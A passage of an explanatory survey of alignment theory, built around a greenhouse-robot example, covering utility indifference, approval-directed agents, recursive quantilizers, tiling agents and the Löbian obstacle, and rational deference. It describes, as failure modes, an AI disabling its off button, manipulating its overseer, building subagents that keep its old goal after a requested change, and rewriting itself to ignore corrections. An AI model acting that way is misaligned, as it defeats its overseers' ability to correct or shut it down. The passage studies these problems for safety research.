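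The two calculations correspond roughly to two theories of rational choice. *Evidential decision theory* rates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it was going to take that action. If the agent learns that it will take over, it has strong evidence that the copy will too. *Causal decision theory* counts only the action's effects, and events in the real greenhouse have no effect on an imaginary society.

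However, causal reasoning may not be quite enough. The copy's actions cause the society's verdict, so a machine that can't tell whether it is the copy might take that effect into account. Demski's remedy requires the machine to act as if it could affect only the real world.

Demski connects the remedy to the idea that beliefs and goals have opposite *directions of fit*: an agent should change its beliefs to match the world, and change the world to match its goals. An agent that makes its goal easier to satisfy changes the goal instead of the world. Demski thinks this picture is too neat and probably badly wrong somewhere.

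A machine that ignores its influence on the goal has no motive to manipulate a real gardener, but it also has no special reason to keep her well informed.

### Paying an agent to accept a new goal

Armstrong had already developed a similar idea, called *utility indifference*, for an AI with an off button. An AI might disable its button, and convincing it that nobody will ever press the button would mean giving it a false belief. Armstrong changes its utility function instead. The shutdown signal passes through a random process that either lets it through or, very rarely, blocks it. For every world in which the signal gets through, the AI assigns the utility of the otherwise identical world in which it doesn't:

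$$U'(w^{\text{through}})=U(w^{\text{blocked}})$$

The AI knows that the button works but behaves as if the signal could never get through, so it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown.

The same method can make an agent indifferent to a change of goal. Suppose it now maximizes *u* and then receives a signal to switch to *v*. Leaving out constants from earlier changes, its utility function becomes

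$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid\text{switch})+\mathbb{E}(u\mid\text{no switch})$$

If the greenhouse machine expects 8 from tomatoes and 10 from peppers, its utility after switching to peppers is *v* − 10 + 8, so it expects 8 either way. If it expects only 3 from peppers, the formula is *v* − 3 + 8, and it still expects 8. This adjustment removes any reason to block the change or bring it about. Once the machine has switched, the added and subtracted numbers are constants and no longer affect which action is best, so it tries to grow as many peppers as it can.

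Armstrong proves that such an agent acts purely for *u* before the change and purely for *v* afterwards, as long as the utilities it can produce are bounded. Unlike conservation of expected ethics, this approach comes with an explicit construction. But the designers still have to make sure the signals lead to a good goal.

Indifference also has drawbacks. Before the change, the machine would burn every pepper seed to grow one extra tomato, because the compensation makes up for any loss of peppers. An indifferent AI also has no motive to protect the off button and might take it apart for materials. Armstrong notes that designers could add a preference for learning, but this would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent.

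A bigger problem arises if the agent can build *subagents*, other agents that act for it. Suppose the greenhouse machine builds a helper for the far end of the building. It can give the helper the goal of growing tomatoes, with or without the machinery for changing that goal. Before the switch, the machine rates both designs by how many tomatoes it would get if no switch ever happened, so they look equally good. If including the machinery lowers a helper's rating by even 0.01, the machine leaves it out. When the gardener later asks for peppers, the machine switches to peppers, but the helper keeps growing tomatoes.

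Armstrong says most indifference designs are reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. The agent has no motive to remove its indifference, but nothing makes it pass it on to the agents it builds. In a related design, the agent might build a subagent with the old goal and then shut itself down. A reader suggested giving zero utility to every history that contains such a shutdown. Armstrong thought this might help, but noted that the agent could still create the subagent.

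### Letting the person judge each action

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which choose the action that a human overseer would rate most highly, without inferring a goal. Demski sees this as the observation-utility method applied to a person. An agent that tries to make the gardener approve of the outcome may gain by manipulating her. If the agent instead relies on her current judgment of its plans, she will reject the plan to manipulate her.

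In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an agent called Arthur whose actions are rated by an overseer called Hugh. The ratings are hypothetical, so they can reflect what Hugh would say if he had powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time to think. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and Hugh can think about each one in depth, the combined system can be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can also help Hugh become a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor. Supporters add that such agents tolerate some errors, because an agent with even a very crude model of people could predict that the user would not approve of being killed.

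Demski objects that designers need a reason to trust the learned model of the overseer's judgement, and that the agent has to compete with agents that plan ahead.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a forum post from March 2026, develops both objections. No person could inspect the billions or trillions of plans a powerful AI would consider, and many would be expressed in terms of a world-model that people can't read. The AI therefore needs a learned substitute for the person, which may differ from that person in important ways. The greenhouse machine's substitute might approve of hanging a photograph in front of the camera when the gardener would not.

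Moving the overseer inside the AI's planning also makes her ignorance a bigger limitation. If the AI considers using a physical effect the gardener doesn't know about, an imitation of her can't judge the plan. An agent that only cares about her opinion of the result could try the plan and show her the tomatoes.

The "IDA" in the title is *iterated distillation and amplification*, Christiano's family of methods for building approval-directed agents. The post expresses doubt that these methods would work well, but suggests that the underlying idea may still work without them, because human pride seems to work in a similar way.

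In the post's example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest. The trick would please Hugh later, but while making the plan, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he rejects it. The post's proposed explanation is *Approval Reward*, a hypothesized part of the brain's innate reward system.

One reader suspected that Alex is honest because Hugh would turn against him if he discovered the truth. Another asked what would correct the imagined approval if it stopped matching what is good. The author replied that the post contains no plan for building a safe AI and only points to something brains can do, since some people act on their self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out.

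That reply leaves open the question about correcting the imagined approval, which matters a great deal for the goal pointer. According to the post, Alex's behaviour depends on what he *believes* Hugh values, and the real Hugh may not care about honesty at all. Pride may show that a capable planner can reject manipulation because it imagines someone's disapproval, but it doesn't show how to keep the imagined person accurate. The author doesn't claim to have solved either of Demski's objections.

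### Feedback on every level of judgement

Each remedy so far has left the designers something new to specify. If they can't write down the goal, the machine has to learn it, but then they must specify how it learns. If they can't do that either, it has to learn how to learn, and so on. *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) proposes a single system that learns at all these levels at once and lets people correct any part of it.

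People would have to be able to give feedback on the system's reasoning as well as its answers. If the system manipulates the gardener into praising the greenhouse, her praise can't discourage the manipulation. But if she can inspect the system's reasoning, she can mark the manipulative step as bad.

The system would also have to generalize from such corrections. When someone deletes a bad hypothesis, a standard Bayesian learner spreads that hypothesis's probability over all the remaining ones, so a nearly identical bad hypothesis becomes slightly more likely rather than less.

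Demski's first attempt at such a system uses *quantilizers*, which deliberately optimize only a little. A quantilizer needs a function that scores options and a "safe" distribution, from which a random choice is very unlikely to be catastrophic. It picks at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution, as ranked by the score. If a random choice from the whole distribution has probability *c* of catastrophe, then

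$$P(\text{catastrophe})\le\frac{c}{q}$$

In the worst case, all the catastrophic options are in the top fraction, and each becomes 1/*q* times as likely. If *c* is one in a million and *q* is 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

*Recursive quantilization* also learns the score and the safe distribution. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski's follow-up, describes the process:

1. People supply an initial safe distribution over question-answering systems and an initial function for scoring them.
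2. Quantilizing produces a new distribution over these systems.
3. One system drawn from it supplies the next scoring function, and another, drawn independently, supplies the next safe distribution.
4. The process quantilizes again and repeats until another round makes no difference.

Each system is evaluated by a different one, which can catch its mistakes. The first round takes people's feedback literally, and later rounds are supposed to interpret it more intelligently. If people see the final system do something stupid, they can add a correction to the first round, where it will rule out systems that behave that way.

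That ideal version assumes unlimited computing power and starts again from all the feedback. A practical version would receive much of its feedback after several rounds. By then, it may be so sure that people are wrong about something important that it stops listening to them.

Repetition also weakens the safety guarantee. If each round carries a risk of up to one in 10,000, the bound on the total risk reaches 1% after 100 rounds and guarantees nothing after 10,000. Demski suggests that catastrophe detection might improve with each round. If the risk halved each round, the total would never exceed two in 10,000. But the systems themselves would have to estimate that risk, and one bad estimate could be catastrophic.

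Random choices can also make the system's values drift, because one bad scoring function can select a bad system, which then supplies another bad function. Demski therefore considered sampling only small changes to a system that is already good. But even a small change could be dangerous if it made the system prefer a successor with the opposite values. He came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

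A reader questioned the aim of feedback at every level, since people may be unable to give any beyond the first few levels. Demski replied that the system could learn what manipulation looks like at the lower levels and apply that knowledge at higher ones. The reader thought a simpler method might be enough for systems well beyond human ability, if people could notice when it began to fail and correct it. That seems more practical, but it depends on the system continuing to accept corrections.

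One way to discourage manipulation is to train the system to treat any feedback that it got by manipulating someone as corrupt. The system would then gain nothing by manipulating the gardener, but it might rewrite itself to ignore any future correction that it expects to be corrupt. This would be disastrous if it misjudged which corrections are corrupt, and Demski leaves open whether a design can prevent both problems.

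## Proving that a successor can be trusted

Suppose the greenhouse machine has learned what the gardener wants and is about to replace its planner with a better one. Under the theorem about realistic agents, it will choose well provided it can work out what each possible policy is worth, but here it can't. The new planner is better because it will find plans the old one would miss, so the old one has to approve it without knowing what those plans are.

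*Vingean reflection* is the ability to trust a later self or a successor to pursue one's goal intelligently without predicting exactly what it will do. MIRI compares this to driving in an unfamiliar city, where the driver plans the route in advance, but not every movement, and relies on a later self to work out the rest. Standard Bayesian decision theory can't describe this kind of trust because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and so could predict everything a rational successor would do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a technical report on the problem, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents it as one part of keeping self-improving machines aligned with human interests.

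Researchers first studied this trust in formal logic because, as Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), logic had well-developed tools for self-reference and probability theory did not.

### Machines that act on proofs

The original model comes from a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, which Eliezer Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). In the model, an agent reasons in a formal system *S*, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic. Its goal is a sentence *G*, such as "the tomatoes are alive at the end of the season". The agent takes an action *a* only if *S* proves

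$$\text{Act}(a)\to G$$

This agent is a *satisficer*. It accepts any action that provably achieves the goal and doesn't look for the best one. One of its possible actions is to start a successor that follows the same rule.

A design *tiles* if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, so the pattern can repeat indefinitely. In Demski's more general definition, a set of properties tiles if, whenever an agent and its successor both have them, no self-modification will change them. Quantilizers, which limit how hard they optimize, probably don't tile; MIRI sees no special reason for a quantilizer to build that limit into its successors.

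Tiling matters even to designers who never intend to let their machine rewrite itself. Demski argues that if the machine would remove its own safety constraints at the first opportunity, the designers are in effect fighting it and must make sure it never gets one.

### The missing step

Call the present machine M₁ and the new one M₂. Write Act₂(*a*) for "M₂ takes action *a*" and □*A* for "*S* proves *A*". To start M₂, M₁ has to prove that doing so achieves *G*. The obvious argument has five lines:

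1. M₂ acts only on proofs, so for every action *a*, Act₂(*a*) → □(Act₂(*a*) → *G*).
2. If M₁ starts M₂, then M₂ takes some action.
3. For that action *a*, therefore, both Act₂(*a*) and □(Act₂(*a*) → *G*) are true.
4. Whatever *S* proves is true, so Act₂(*a*) → *G*.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give *G*.

M₁ can establish line 1 by reading M₂'s program. It can establish line 2 if, for example, M₂ has a slow but reliable method to fall back on. Line 4 is the difficult one because it requires *soundness*, the principle that □*A* → *A* for every sentence *A*. M₁ could avoid relying on soundness by proving Act₂(*a*) → *G* separately for each action *a* that M₂ might take, but then M₁ would have done M₂'s work itself.

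The principle looks harmless, since M₁ relies on *S* for everything it does. But Martin Löb proved in the 1950s that a system like *S* can establish □*A* → *A* only for sentences it can already prove:

$$\text{If } S \text{ proves } \Box A\to A,\ \text{then } S \text{ proves } A.$$

Let *A* be the sentence "if M₂ opens the unlabelled canister, the tomatoes will live". If *S* proves □*A* → *A*, it also proves *A*, even if the canister holds weedkiller. The same is true for every other action, so a machine that could prove line 4 for all of them could also prove that each one achieves the goal, and its rule would permit any of them. If *S* proved the principle for all sentences, it would even prove 0 = 1. The *Löbian obstacle* is that a consistent machine therefore can't prove that a successor with the same proof power reasons correctly.

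### Why Löb's theorem holds

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists the four conditions that the proof needs:

- **Self-reference:** for any *A* there is a sentence ψ that amounts to "if *S* proves this sentence, then *A*". In symbols, *S* proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → *A*).
- **Necessitation:** if *S* proves *B*, it also proves □*B*.
- **Distribution:** *S* proves □(*B* → *C*) → (□*B* → □*C*).
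- **Axiom 4:** *S* proves □*B* → □□*B*.

Now suppose that *S* proves □*A* → *A*. It can then prove each of the following lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → *A*), which is half of the self-reference condition.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □*A*), from line 1 by necessitation and two uses of distribution.
3. □ψ → □*A*, because □ψ implies □□ψ by axiom 4.
4. □ψ → *A*, from line 3 and the supposition.
5. ψ, because line 4 is exactly what ψ is equivalent to.
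6. □ψ, from line 5 by necessitation.
7. *A*, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which *A* is 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is then equivalent to "*S* is consistent", and a consistent *S* can't prove it.

Ahrenbach notes that □ can also stand for what an agent believes or knows. The most common logics of belief and knowledge meet all the conditions once the agent can consider sentences about itself. The standard logic of belief commits an agent to holding that it never believes a contradiction, and this leads it to believe one. Ahrenbach therefore proposes two weaker logics that avoid the obstacle. For instance, if an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it, axiom 4 doesn't hold and the derivation fails at line 3. Giving up axiom 4 isn't an option for M₁, because proof in an ordinary system that includes arithmetic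 always satisfies it.

The obstacle also affects machines that don't build independent successors. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine with an assistant that only proves theorems. The assistant reports a proof of a sentence that would permit some action. The machine knows that the assistant reasons in *S*, but it can't conclude that the sentence is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

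### How trust runs out

Each agent can satisfy line 4 by giving its successor a weaker system than its own. Let *S*₀ be arithmetic plus some facts about the greenhouse. *S*₁ adds to *S*₀ the principle that whatever *S*₀ proves is true, and *S*₂ does the same for *S*₁. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because no system includes that principle about its own proofs.

| Machine | System it reasons in | Successors it can approve |
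|---|---|---|
| First | *S*₂ | Machines that use *S*₁ or *S*₀ |
| Second | *S*₁ | Machines that use *S*₀ |
| Third | *S*₀ | None that use *S*₀ or anything stronger |

The first machine knows that the second will act only if *S*₁ proves that the action achieves *G*, and *S*₂ includes the principle that such proofs are correct. The first machine can therefore start the second without foreseeing its actions, even if one of them is to start the third. Each successor is a better planner than its predecessor but uses a weaker logic. The second machine could prove that *S*₀ is consistent, but the third can't, and it can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

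Starting at a higher level allows more generations, but still only a finite number. A machine that begins with *S*₁₀₀ gets a hundred. A machine whose system trusts *S*ₙ for every *n* can give its successor any level, even a million, but that level limits the number of later generations. The limit could also affect a machine that never builds another, because its own future self is in effect a successor. Such a machine may have to use up a level whenever it relies on conclusions it has yet to reach.

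### Chains without an end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions, each of which Weaver describes as an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify starting the next and none is weaker than a minimum fixed in advance.

One of these constructions, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the countdown with an unspecified number κ. Each agent reasons as if κ levels of trust remain, and it trusts a successor that reasons as if κ − 1 remain. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* (Squark, 2014) explains that no agent, however late in the chain, finds that κ has reached zero, because no agent ever discovers anything about κ, so each can always approve the next.

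The drawback is that an endless countdown has no interpretation in ordinary whole numbers, since counting down from any whole number reaches zero after finitely many steps. Weaver finds the constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem fundamentally.

An agent whose versions each trust the next can also postpone its goal forever. Suppose the goal is for someone to plant the seeds eventually, with no deadline. Each morning, the agent can plant them or leave the job to its next version. If it trusts that version to do only what achieves the goal, it can conclude that someone will plant the seeds, and so leave the job for tomorrow. If every later version reasons the same way, nobody ever plants them. The mistake can't be detected on any particular day, because "someone will plant the seeds eventually" is compatible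 with any finite number of days without planting.

MIRI regards the *procrastination paradox* as the opposite danger to the Löbian obstacle. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is inconsistent, while one that does so without a reason tends to be consistent but wrong. A good theory has to avoid both problems.

Later work extended the logical approach to somewhat better planners called *meliorizers*, which start with a fallback policy and change it only for something provably better. A meliorizer is more ambitious than a satisficer but doesn't search for the best possible policy. Soares and Fallenstein showed that certain proof-based agents tile in environments about which they can prove some basic properties. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) builds on this by showing that causal graphs (networks of variables linked by cause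 and effect) with a particular structure are one such environment. The tiling result guarantees nothing for an agent that can't prove those properties of its own environment.

### Weaver's weaker form of trust

The designers can solve the theorem-proving assistant's problem with a simple patch that lets a proof of □*A* permit any action that a proof of *A* would permit. But Weaver shows that this patch isn't general enough. Even if the machine proved that, for every day *n*, *S* proves "the pump won't flood the greenhouse on day *n*", it still couldn't conclude that the pump will never flood the greenhouse.

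Even when a consistent system *S* that includes arithmetic can prove that it proves a statement for every number *n*, it cannot always conclude that the statement holds for every *n*. Every possible proof in *S* has a code number. Let *A*(*n*) be the sentence "*n* is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1". *S* can prove that it proves *A*(*n*) for every *n*. If *n* is not such a code, a finite check confirms this, so *S* proves *A*(*n*). If *n* is such a code, *S* is inconsistent and proves everything, including *A*(*n*). If *S* could then conclude that *A*(*n*) holds for every *n*, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

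Weaver's remedy is to add a new predicate to the system. As(*A*) means that *A* is *assertible*, or that there is a perfect rational justification for it. The main rules are:

- From *A*, one may infer As(*A*).
- If *A* → *B* and *A* are both assertible, so is *B*.
- If every instance *A*(*n*) is assertible, so is "*A*(*n*) for all *n*".

Weaver deliberately includes no rule that leads from As(*A*) back to *A*, because using one would assume that every justification is sound, including those that use the rule itself. He also drops the classical assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

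The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible:

$$\Box A\to\text{As}(A)$$

This is weaker than □*A* → *A*, so Löb's theorem can't be used to derive every sentence from it. Weaver also proves that, if the original system's axioms are true, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. In that case, it never proves that such a sentence is assertible either, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on for any finite number of repetitions.

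Designers can then let As(*A*) permit any action that *A* permits. In the pump example, the machine infers for each day that safety on that day is assertible. It then infers that safety on all days is assertible, which is enough for it to act.

A successor that acts for itself needs more. Suppose M₂ acts only when it can prove that its action makes *G* assertible *k* times over, written Asᵏ(*G*). M₁ reasons as follows:

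1. M₂ will take some action *a*, and the system proves Act₂(*a*) → Asᵏ(*G*).
2. Every theorem is assertible, so As(Act₂(*a*) → Asᵏ(*G*)).
3. M₂ takes the action, so As(Act₂(*a*)).
4. Therefore As(Asᵏ(*G*)), which is Asᵏ⁺¹(*G*).

M₁ can start M₂ if M₁'s standard is one level looser than M₂'s. All the machines can use the same logic, which is an advantage over the descending systems, but the levels of their standards still count down, so three machines can use levels 2, 1 and 0. For an endless chain, Weaver adds symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with an axiom for each that κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all these axioms at once, but some satisfy any finite set of them. Since a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many, adding the axioms doesn't make a consistent system inconsistent.

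The machines in this chain prove only that *G* is assertible some unspecified number of times over, and the logic has no rule for deriving *G* from that. The theorem about false sentences covers only ordinary finite numbers of repetitions, so it doesn't settle how far a proof about κ₁ repetitions can be trusted. The derivation also doesn't prevent procrastination. M₁ needs to establish only that M₂ will act in some way, and starting another machine counts, so every machine in the chain could be permitted to leave the planting to the next.

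### Limiting what the successor may do

Weaver mentions a more modest alternative, in which the second agent thinks but does not act. It then becomes a theorem-proving assistant again, and the rule for assertible sentences is enough. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that it cannot change some parts of its code. The planner might be able to rewrite its proof search, but never the part that decides which proofs permit which actions.

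A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* similarly suggested that researchers could assume a fixed top level in the learning algorithm and let everything below it become very powerful. Demski answered that if designers don't know what algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. A fixed top level is therefore a safeguard only if nothing below can bypass it. Designers might be able to establish this for a program as transparent as the greenhouse planner, but it would be much harder for a large trained network.

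### Self-trust without certainty

The proof of Löb's theorem depends on certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, though he didn't prove that any such agents tile.

The oracle used in reflective AIXI can let probabilistic agents reason about themselves, because it can report the output of any computation, including the agent's own. Demski objects that trusting someone is easy when you can foresee their every action. An agent with this oracle does not need Vingean reflection, and no feasible machine could have the oracle.

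*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed in 2016, comes closer to the real situation. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes more. Its defining condition is that if these probabilities are treated as prices in a betting market, no trader with reasonable computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

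A logical inductor has a form of self-trust. Roughly, for any sentence *A* and probability *p*,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A\mid P_{\text{later}}(A)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

The inductor already gives *A* a probability of about 0.9 or more on the supposition that it will later give *A* a probability above 0.9. It does not need to predict the calculations that will lead it there. For example, before analysing a complicated pump program, the greenhouse machine could trust its later verdict on whether the program ever opens two valves at once.

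Self-reference still causes some trouble. Let *A* be the sentence "the machine's later probability for *A* is at most one half". If the machine supposes that this probability will be above one half, then *A* is false, and the machine should give it a probability of 0. The theorem avoids this problem by blurring the threshold, so that a probability slightly above one half counts as only partly above it. A proof-based agent can't approximate in this way, because a sentence either has a proof or doesn't.

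This kind of trust is also limited. The guarantee holds only as computation grows without bound, and the machine can't use it to determine when its probabilities have become reliable. It covers later beliefs of the same inductor, whereas a new planner might use a different method. Because it covers only beliefs, showing that a machine would leave its decisions to its later self requires a further argument. Demski mentions only a "limited tiling result" for a decision theory based on logical induction.

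Even so, Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions seem less suspicious. Demski also thinks it better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to demand a proof of safety for every action. Demski and colleagues accordingly went on to study agents that maximize expected utility. This seems the right direction, since the greenhouse machine will never have a proof that the tomatoes will survive the winter, and so can do nothing if it strictly follows the proof-based rule.

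### What the proof is about

In every version of the proof-based model, someone has to write the sentence *G* that the machine reasons about. If *G* is about the camera's picture instead of the tomatoes, M₁ can correctly prove that M₂ will achieve *G*, even if M₂ does so with a photograph. A design that tiles passes this mistake on to every later machine. A proof also depends on its axioms about the greenhouse. If one of them describes the weedkiller as fertilizer, the machine can validly prove that opening the canister will help.

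MIRI treats trust in a successor as a separate problem from *value loading*, getting the right goal into an agent in the first place. Self-trust in a logical inductor doesn't solve value loading either. It lets a machine rely on its later probability for a sentence, but the meaning of the sentence comes from elsewhere. Demski thinks researchers could completely solve tiling for logically uncertain agents and still learn little about when people can trust an AI, because that work mainly covers machines whose values are already fully specified.

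## When it is rational to let another agent decide

Even without a proof, the greenhouse machine can compare the expected loss from deciding for itself with the expected loss from letting someone else decide. Suppose it gives frost tonight a probability of 0.4. Covering the plants means a loss of 2, and frost on uncovered plants means a loss of 10. Leaving them uncovered has an expected loss of 4, so the machine covers them and accepts the loss of 2.

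The gardener is better at predicting frost. Her forecast is right 90% of the time, on frosty and mild nights alike, and she covers the plants whenever she expects frost. If the machine lets her decide, there are four possible outcomes:

| Weather | Her forecast | Probability | What she does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | Frost | 0.36 | Covers the plants | 2 |
| Frost | Mild | 0.04 | Leaves them uncovered | 10 |
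| Mild | Frost | 0.06 | Covers the plants | 2 |
| Mild | Mild | 0.54 | Leaves them uncovered | 0 |

The average cost is 1.24, so the machine should let her decide. It can work this out without knowing what she will forecast tonight. But the calculation covers only one decision, and a machine that builds a successor hands over all its later decisions. Such a machine needs a condition under which it can expect another agent's choices to be at least as good as its own in every decision.

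### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a condition for trusting one's own later opinions, in a paper called *Belief and the Will*. According to his *reflection principle*, for any statement *A* and probability *r*,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A\mid P_{\text{later}}(A)=r\big)=r$$

Someone who learns that they will be 90% confident of frost this evening should be 90% confident of it now. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities one might have later.

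One argument for the principle is that an agent that violates it can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the machine now gives frost a probability of 0.4 but knows that this evening it will give frost a probability of 0.7, whatever the weather. It will now sell a promise to pay 1 if there is frost for 0.41. This evening, it will buy the same promise from someone else for 0.69. The two promises cancel out, and the machine has lost 0.28.

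Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of the critics' counterexamples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disorder his mind. If the machine knows that a faulty sensor will raise its estimate to 0.7, then 0.4 may well be the right probability now. The sure loss is a reason for the machine to prevent itself from betting in the evening, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. According to Briggs, philosophers sometimes take such counterexamples to threaten *conditionalization*, the standard rule for learning from evidence, because a similar betting argument supports that rule.

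Reflection can also describe trust in another agent, if the expert's probability replaces the later one. But it then rules out some good experts. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert *modest* if it isn't certain that its own probabilities are the expert ones. Suppose a new planner gives frost a probability of 0.8 on frosty nights and 0.1 on mild ones, but can't inspect its own estimates. If the old machine learns that the planner's estimate is 0.8, it should be certain of frost. Reflection requires it to be only 80% sure, so the machine can't satisfy Reflection, even though the planner's estimate is closer to the truth every night than the machine's own 0.4.

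A popular fix is to adopt the probabilities the expert would have if it learned its own estimates. Dorst and colleagues object that this permits deferring to experts who are reliably wrong. A planner that gives frost a probability of 0.1 on frosty nights and 0.9 on mild ones would qualify, because it could infer the weather correctly if it saw its own estimate. But it can't see its estimate, so it covers the plants on every mild night and leaves them uncovered in every frost, with an expected loss of 5.2.

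### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition called *total trust*. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(X\mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t\big)\ge t$$

Here π stands for the probabilities of the agent who defers, and 𝔼(*X*) for the expert's estimate of *X*, whatever it turns out to be. *X* can be any quantity that has a numerical value in each possible world. A statement counts as a quantity that is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so an estimate of it is its probability. If the agent learns only that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, its own estimate must be at least *t*. Applying the condition to −*X* shows that if the agent learns only that the expert's estimate is at most *t*, its own must be at most *t*.

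The planner that gives frost a probability of 0.8 or 0.1 meets this condition. If the machine learns that the planner's estimate is at least 0.8, its own estimate rises to 1. If it learns only that the planner's estimate is at least 0.1, which is always true, its own stays at 0.4. The condition allows an expert to be too cautious in this way.

Whether the machine can totally trust the gardener depends on how confident she is. Suppose she forgets that most nights are mild, and gives frost a probability of 0.9 after a forecast of frost and 0.1 after a forecast of a mild night. In the table, frost follows only 0.36/0.42, or about 86%, of her frost forecasts. So when the machine learns that her estimate is at least 0.9, it should give frost a probability of only about 0.86. This is below 0.9, so total trust fails.

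This failure does no harm when covering the plants costs 2. If covering them costs 8.8 instead, the gardener covers them after a frost forecast, because she expects to lose 9 if she doesn't. Letting her decide then has an expected loss of 0.42 × 8.8 + 0.4, or about 4.10. The machine would do slightly better by leaving the plants uncovered every night, which has an expected loss of 4.

### Why delegation requires total trust

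Dorst and colleagues say that an agent *values* an expert if, for every possible decision, the agent expects the expert's choice to do at least as well as any option the agent could pick itself. The expert chooses using its own probabilities and the agent's payoffs. They prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, an agent values an expert if and only if it totally trusts the expert.

One direction of the proof generalizes the example of the expensive covers. Suppose total trust fails, so the agent's estimate of *X* is below *t* even after it learns that the expert's is at least *t*. Suppose also that the choice is between *X* and a fixed sum below *t*. If the sum is close enough to *t*, the expert takes *X* exactly when its estimate is at least *t*, and in those cases the agent expects *X* to be worth less than the sum. The agent would therefore rather take the sum every time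 than let the expert choose.

For the other direction, suppose that the agent totally trusts the expert but, in some decision, expects an option *O* to do better than the expert's choice. Let *S* be the payoff from whatever the expert chooses, and assume that the expert never rates two options as exactly equal. These assumptions lead to a contradiction:

1. The agent expects *O* − *S* to be positive. If the expert's estimate of it were zero or less in every world, total trust would make the agent's estimate zero or less too. So in some world, the expert also expects *O* to do better than *S*. A modest expert can expect this because it isn't sure what the expert will choose.
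2. Find the world and the option for which the expert expects the largest advantage over *S*. Call the option *O*\* and the advantage *M*, which must be positive. The expert chooses *O*\* in that world, since an option it rated more highly would have a larger advantage.
3. In a world where the expert chooses something else, it rates *O*\* below its choice, so it expects *O*\* to have an advantage of less than *M*. Its estimate of *O*\* − *S* therefore reaches *M* only in worlds where it chooses *O*\*.
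4. In those worlds, *S* is the payoff from *O*\*, so *O*\* − *S* is exactly 0. An agent that learns that the expert's estimate is at least *M* must then have an estimate of 0, which contradicts total trust.

Dorst and colleagues handle ties in an appendix.

Trusting an expert's probabilities for statements, even conditional ones, isn't enough to make it rational to let the expert decide. Kevin Dorst had conjectured that it was, but the 2021 paper contains a counterexample with three possible worlds. The expert passes this weaker test, yet in every world it would accept a gamble that pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which world is real. The agent gives those worlds probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so it expects to lose 0.26 if the expert decides.

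Total trust is also closely connected to accuracy. A *strictly proper* score penalizes inaccurate estimates so that people expect to do best by reporting what they really think. Squared error is an example. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) restates a theorem from Dorst and colleagues that covers one quantity at a time. The theorem says that an agent totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when it expects the expert to be at least as accurate as itself by every such score. The overconfident gardener has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the machine. But she would do worse than the machine by a strictly proper score that put nearly all its weight on decisions like the one with covers at 8.8.

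### Trust about one question

Few experts deserve trust about everything. The gardener may know about frost but nothing about pumps. The forum post *Local Trust* explains how to restrict total trust to one question, such as whether it will rain. The condition must then explicitly cover both sides of the threshold.

In the post's example, a forecaster called Alice gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. A listener who learns that her forecast is 75% or above should give rain a probability of 75%. A listener who learns that it is exactly 75% should give rain 70%, so Alice is somewhat overconfident at that level. She still passes because the days when she is certain raise the average. The greenhouse gardener fails because she has no forecasts above 0.9 to make up for her overconfidence.

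A listener can do even better by correcting Alice's estimate and then making the choice itself. The greenhouse machine could likewise ask the gardener for her forecast and decide about the covers itself. With covers at 8.8, it would leave the plants uncovered and avoid the extra cost. Delegation makes sense when this isn't practical, for instance because the decision is urgent or the expert's reasoning is too complicated to pass on, as a better planner's reasoning may be.

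### When the goals differ

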